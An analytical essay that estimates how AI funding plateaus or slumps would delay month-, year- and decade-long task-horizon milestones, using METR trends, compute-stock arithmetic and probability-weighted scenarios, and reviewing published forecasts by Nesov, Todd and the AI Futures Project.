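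## Working out the delay under different funding paths

When AI reaches a milestone depends on how many times its time horizon must double first and how long each doubling takes. In early 2026, METR could say only that the best model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away (the base-2 logarithm of 10.4). Getting there would take 13.5 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 27 months if it doubled every eight.

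GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. A working month is 2.1 doublings beyond that, which would take about 8 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. Halving the pace would now delay reaching it by 8 months instead of 13.5, because some of the doublings have already happened.

The new starting point is rough because, as Faisal notes, METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, every date below moves back by one doubling time.

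Month-long tasks are too close for a funding cut to delay them much, so the calculation needs harder milestones as well.

| Milestone | Hours | Doublings from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 167 | 2.1 |
| Working year | 2,000 | 5.6 |
| Ten working years | 20,000 | 9.0 |

If real work stays ten times harder than METR's tasks, AI would manage month-long jobs in an ordinary company at about the time it reached a working year on METR's scale. Nobody has tested AI on anything close to a ten-year task, so the ten-year row stands for any distant milestone.

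### From money to dates

The calculation compares three paths for world AI spending. In the first, spending keeps growing fast until 2030. In the second, it flattens in 2028. In the third, it halves in 2027 and then takes three years to recover.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | +44% a year to 2030, then flat | Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, continued |
| Plateau | +44% in 2027, flat from 2028 | JPMorgan's timing |
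| Slump | −50% in 2027, back to the 2026 level in 2030, then flat | A stress test, not a forecast |
| Spending before 2027 | +70% a year | Recent history, rounded |
| Compute per dollar | +45% a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Life of a chip | Five years | A round figure |
| Developers' research compute | Slows in proportion to the world's stock of compute | A simplification |
| Time horizon | Doubles every four months at the recent rate of compute growth, and more slowly as compute slows | METR's recent trend and the theory of Whitfill and colleagues |
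| Starting point | 40 hours in September 2026 | METR's November update |

On the fast path, spending by the five largest builders rises from $800 billion to $3.4 trillion in 2030, about 9% of US GDP.

Here is how the calculation works for the plateau in 2028:

1. If companies buy 100 units of compute in 2026, they buy 209 in 2027 (100 × 1.44 × 1.45) and 303 in 2028 (209 × 1.45).
2. Adding up the last five years of purchases, the stock grows from 372 units at the end of 2027 to 669 a year later, or by a factor of 1.795.
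3. The stock had been growing by a factor of 2.465 a year. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is now 65% of the old rate (ln 1.795 ÷ ln 2.465).
4. The time horizon therefore also grows at 65% of its old rate, and one doubling takes 6.2 months instead of four.

The next table gives the yearly growth of the stock, with the months per doubling in brackets.

| Year | Fast growth | Plateau | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
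| 2027 | 2.2× (4.5) | 2.2× (4.5) | 1.4× (10.3) |
| 2028 | 2.2× (4.7) | 1.8× (6.2) | 1.5× (8.5) |
| 2029 | 2.1× (4.8) | 1.6× (7.4) | 1.6× (7.5) |
| 2030 | 2.1× (4.9) | 1.5× (8.3) | 1.7× (6.9) |
| 2031 | 1.7× (6.5) | 1.5× (9.1) | 1.5× (8.3) |

By 2030, AI improves faster in the slump than in the plateau, even though companies are spending less. The pace depends on how fast the stock of compute grows, and it grows faster when budgets are recovering than when they are flat. But the recovery doesn't replace the lost compute, and at the end of 2030 the slump leaves the world with only 28% of the compute it would have had on the fast path.

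| Milestone | Fast growth | Plateau | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | May 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 (6 months late) |
| Working year | October 2028 | January 2029 (3 months late) | April 2030 (18 months late) |
| Ten working years | February 2030 | March 2031 (13 months late) | May 2032 (28 months late) |

The delays are measured against the fast path, which is a little slower than the recent trend because its spending grows by 44% a year instead of 70%.

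These dates assume that slower compute growth affects models immediately, but the effect may lag. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay about what happens when AI funding stops growing, guesses with low confidence that if developers stopped adding compute and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. Developers would find better uses for the chips and people they already had. If every effect in the table arrived two years late, the plateau would delay none of the three milestones, and the slump would delay only the last, by ten months. The real lag is probably shorter, since if a developer couldn't afford a larger training run, the effect would show up in its next model.

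### What matters most

Each row below changes one assumption in the plateau path and compares the result with a fast path that has the same change.

| Change to the plateau path | Delay to working-year tasks | Delay to ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 13 months |
| Spending flattens in 2027 | 10 months | 24 months |
| Spending flattens in 2029 | 0 | 5 months |
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 2 months | 10 months |
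| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Automated research makes up half of the lost speed | 1 month | 5 months |

The doubling time matters most. At four months per doubling, AI covers 58% of the distance from its January 2027 level to working-year tasks before spending flattens. At seven months, it covers only 30%, and the rest happens at the slower pace that follows. The doubling time also matters without a plateau. On the fast path, working-year tasks arrive in October 2028 if the doubling time is four months and in June 2030 if it is seven, so getting the doubling time wrong causes a larger forecasting error than missing the plateau.

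The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Progress could also slow while money is plentiful, once reinforcement learning stops taking a growing share of compute. *METR Time Horizons* projected this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures don't show it yet.

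The plateau's start date has the second-largest effect on the delay. Moving it from 2029 to 2027 adds 10 months for working-year tasks and 19 months for ten-year tasks.

Automated research matters less in this table, partly because a plateau in 2028 causes little delay for it to remove. It matters more if progress is slower. With a seven-month doubling time, the delay in reaching working-year tasks falls from 17 months to 6 if automated research makes up half of the lost speed.

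A survey at OpenAI gives some idea of how much compute research agents are worth. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. On the plateau path, the world has 17% less compute than on the fast path at the end of 2028, 36% less at the end of 2029 and 53% less at the end of 2030. A gain worth 30% of compute would therefore cover the shortfall until some time in 2029. But today's agents already contribute to today's pace of progress, so only further improvements in agents would help cover the shortfall.

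Running the agents also costs money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents per day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower, but usage rose by 62% in one month. A developer short of compute would have to ration its agents when it most needed them to replace larger experiments.

(If automation instead made progress faster in general, it would shorten the doubling time, which has a much bigger effect.)

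### Weighting the paths

A forecaster who doesn't know which path will happen can give each one a probability. With illustrative probabilities of 40% for fast growth, 45% for the plateau and 15% for the slump, the weighted average delay is about one month for month-long tasks, four months for working-year tasks and ten months for ten-year tasks.

The average delays leave out most of what a forecaster needs to know. The milestone for month-long tasks has an 85% chance of no delay and a 15% chance of a six-month delay. Adding ten months to every milestone would be far too pessimistic about 2027 and, if a slump came, too optimistic about the 2030s.

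The doubling time is uncertain too. If it is equally likely to be four or seven months, combining it with the three funding paths gives six scenarios. The plateau with a four-month doubling time, for example, has a probability of 0.45 × 0.5, or 22.5%. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability across all six scenarios reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Earliest | Median | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
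| Working month | May 2027 | Late 2027 | January 2029 |
| Working year | October 2028 | Spring 2030 | January 2033 |
| Ten working years | February 2030 | Early 2033 | Mid-2037 |

The range grows from less than two years for the nearest milestone to more than seven for the most distant.

Treating path and pace as independent probably understates the chances of early and late arrival. Fast progress attracts customers and investors, while slow progress makes a plateau more likely. Suppose the weights are 60% for fast growth, 35% for the plateau and 5% for the slump with a four-month doubling time, and 20%, 55% and 25% with a seven-month doubling time. Each path is as likely on average as before, but the chance that working-year tasks arrive by January 2029 rises from 42.5% to 47.5%, and the chance that they arrive in November 2031 or later rises from 30% to 40%.

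The true tail of late dates is longer than the six combinations show, because they all assume that chips keep improving by 45% a year and that extra compute keeps its full effect. If returns to compute diminish, as one version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues allows, the late dates are delayed much more than the early ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly explains that its own forecasts have a long tail because it expects growth in compute and human labour to slow in later years. Replying to a reader, it added that if a milestone began to look later than expected, its forecasters might become less certain of the date, because the probability would spread over more years.

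### What published forecasts assume about money

Nesov makes the clearest argument that funding will run out, based on the cost of the largest single training system. Systems built in 2024 cost about $4–5 billion, and he estimated that the one planned for 2026 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion. Computing power had been growing 3.55-fold a year and cost 2.35-fold. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

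If funding stopped growing, the largest system would improve only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. He expects training compute to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take about 22 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), or until around 2050.

His 2028 system looks more affordable than it did when he wrote, since Amazon alone is spending more than it would cost this year. The 2030 system is still a serious obstacle, because it would cost almost as much as the five largest builders are spending in 2026, and about two thirds of their yearly spending in the plateau path.

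The 2050 date is less certain. One commenter expected more growth in chip production and arrived at a rate of 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to 17 years. Chipmakers might also accept lower profit margins, but Nesov replied that this would shorten it by less than three years. Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure of 45% a year implies a wait of about 20 years.

The 22-year estimate also includes only growth in computing power. If better methods also tripled efficiency each year regardless of funding, effective compute would grow about 1.5 million-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next increase of that size would take only ten years, until about 2038. But if better methods depend on more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the next increase would again take close to 22 years. Nesov adds that developers will have run short of natural text by then. A 2028 model of the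 kind he describes would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens, and he suggests developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times.

In 2025 he also doubted that reinforcement learning could give models new abilities rather than draw out existing ones. Horizons have since grown from a few hours at most to about a week, which makes that limit look less severe.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic about the next few years but expects a similar squeeze. He argued in 2025 that AI could match people at most knowledge work by 2030, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 10%. He expected larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agents to keep improving models until at least 2028. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives his more recent estimate that the best models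 can complete tasks of 30–40 hours on their own, which is close to METR's result.

Todd's argument requires much less money than the industry now spends. He thought the largest companies could pay for a $10 billion training run out of profits. AI revenue was then just over $10 billion a year and more than tripling annually, and he thought it would soon be enough to fund such a run by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in well over $100 billion a year, so revenue has so far grown as much as his argument requires.

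He expected growth in compute and research staff to slow sometime between 2028 and 2032. Either AI would be contributing substantially to AI research by then, or progress would slow and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall. He gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day.

His example of the slower future seems too pessimistic. He wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. At those rates, the leap would take 2.5 × ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5, or about seven years. Fourteen years would be about right if their combined growth were only 50% a year.

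A fixed delay moves every date in a forecast equally, but a drop in the yearly chance of a breakthrough moves the later dates much more than the median. Suppose a breakthrough has a 15% chance of happening each year from 2027. If that chance never changes, the median date is spring 2031 and there is a 75% chance of a breakthrough by mid-2035. If it drops to 5% after 2030, the median moves by only about half a year, to autumn 2031, but the 75% date moves to 2045. The percentages are invented, but any forecast of this kind will show the same pattern.

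The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, so slower spending would push the forecast date back by slowing the growth of compute.

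These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible. They allow for compute growth to slow eventually, but not for lenders suddenly refusing to fund data centres in 2028. In the plateau path, a milestone due in mid-2028 would arrive only two months late, so the group's median would hardly change, but a milestone due at the start of 2032 would arrive more than two years late.

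Some forecast timelines are so short that a plateau in 2028 would come too late to matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away. He allows that bottlenecks could prevent this, and a shortage of compute could be one.

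*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that most such forecasts start from too high a level. It finds that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can do. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings. Closing it would take a little over two years at four months per doubling, but almost four and a half years at eight, so the lower the true starting point, the longer the delay a funding slowdown would cause.
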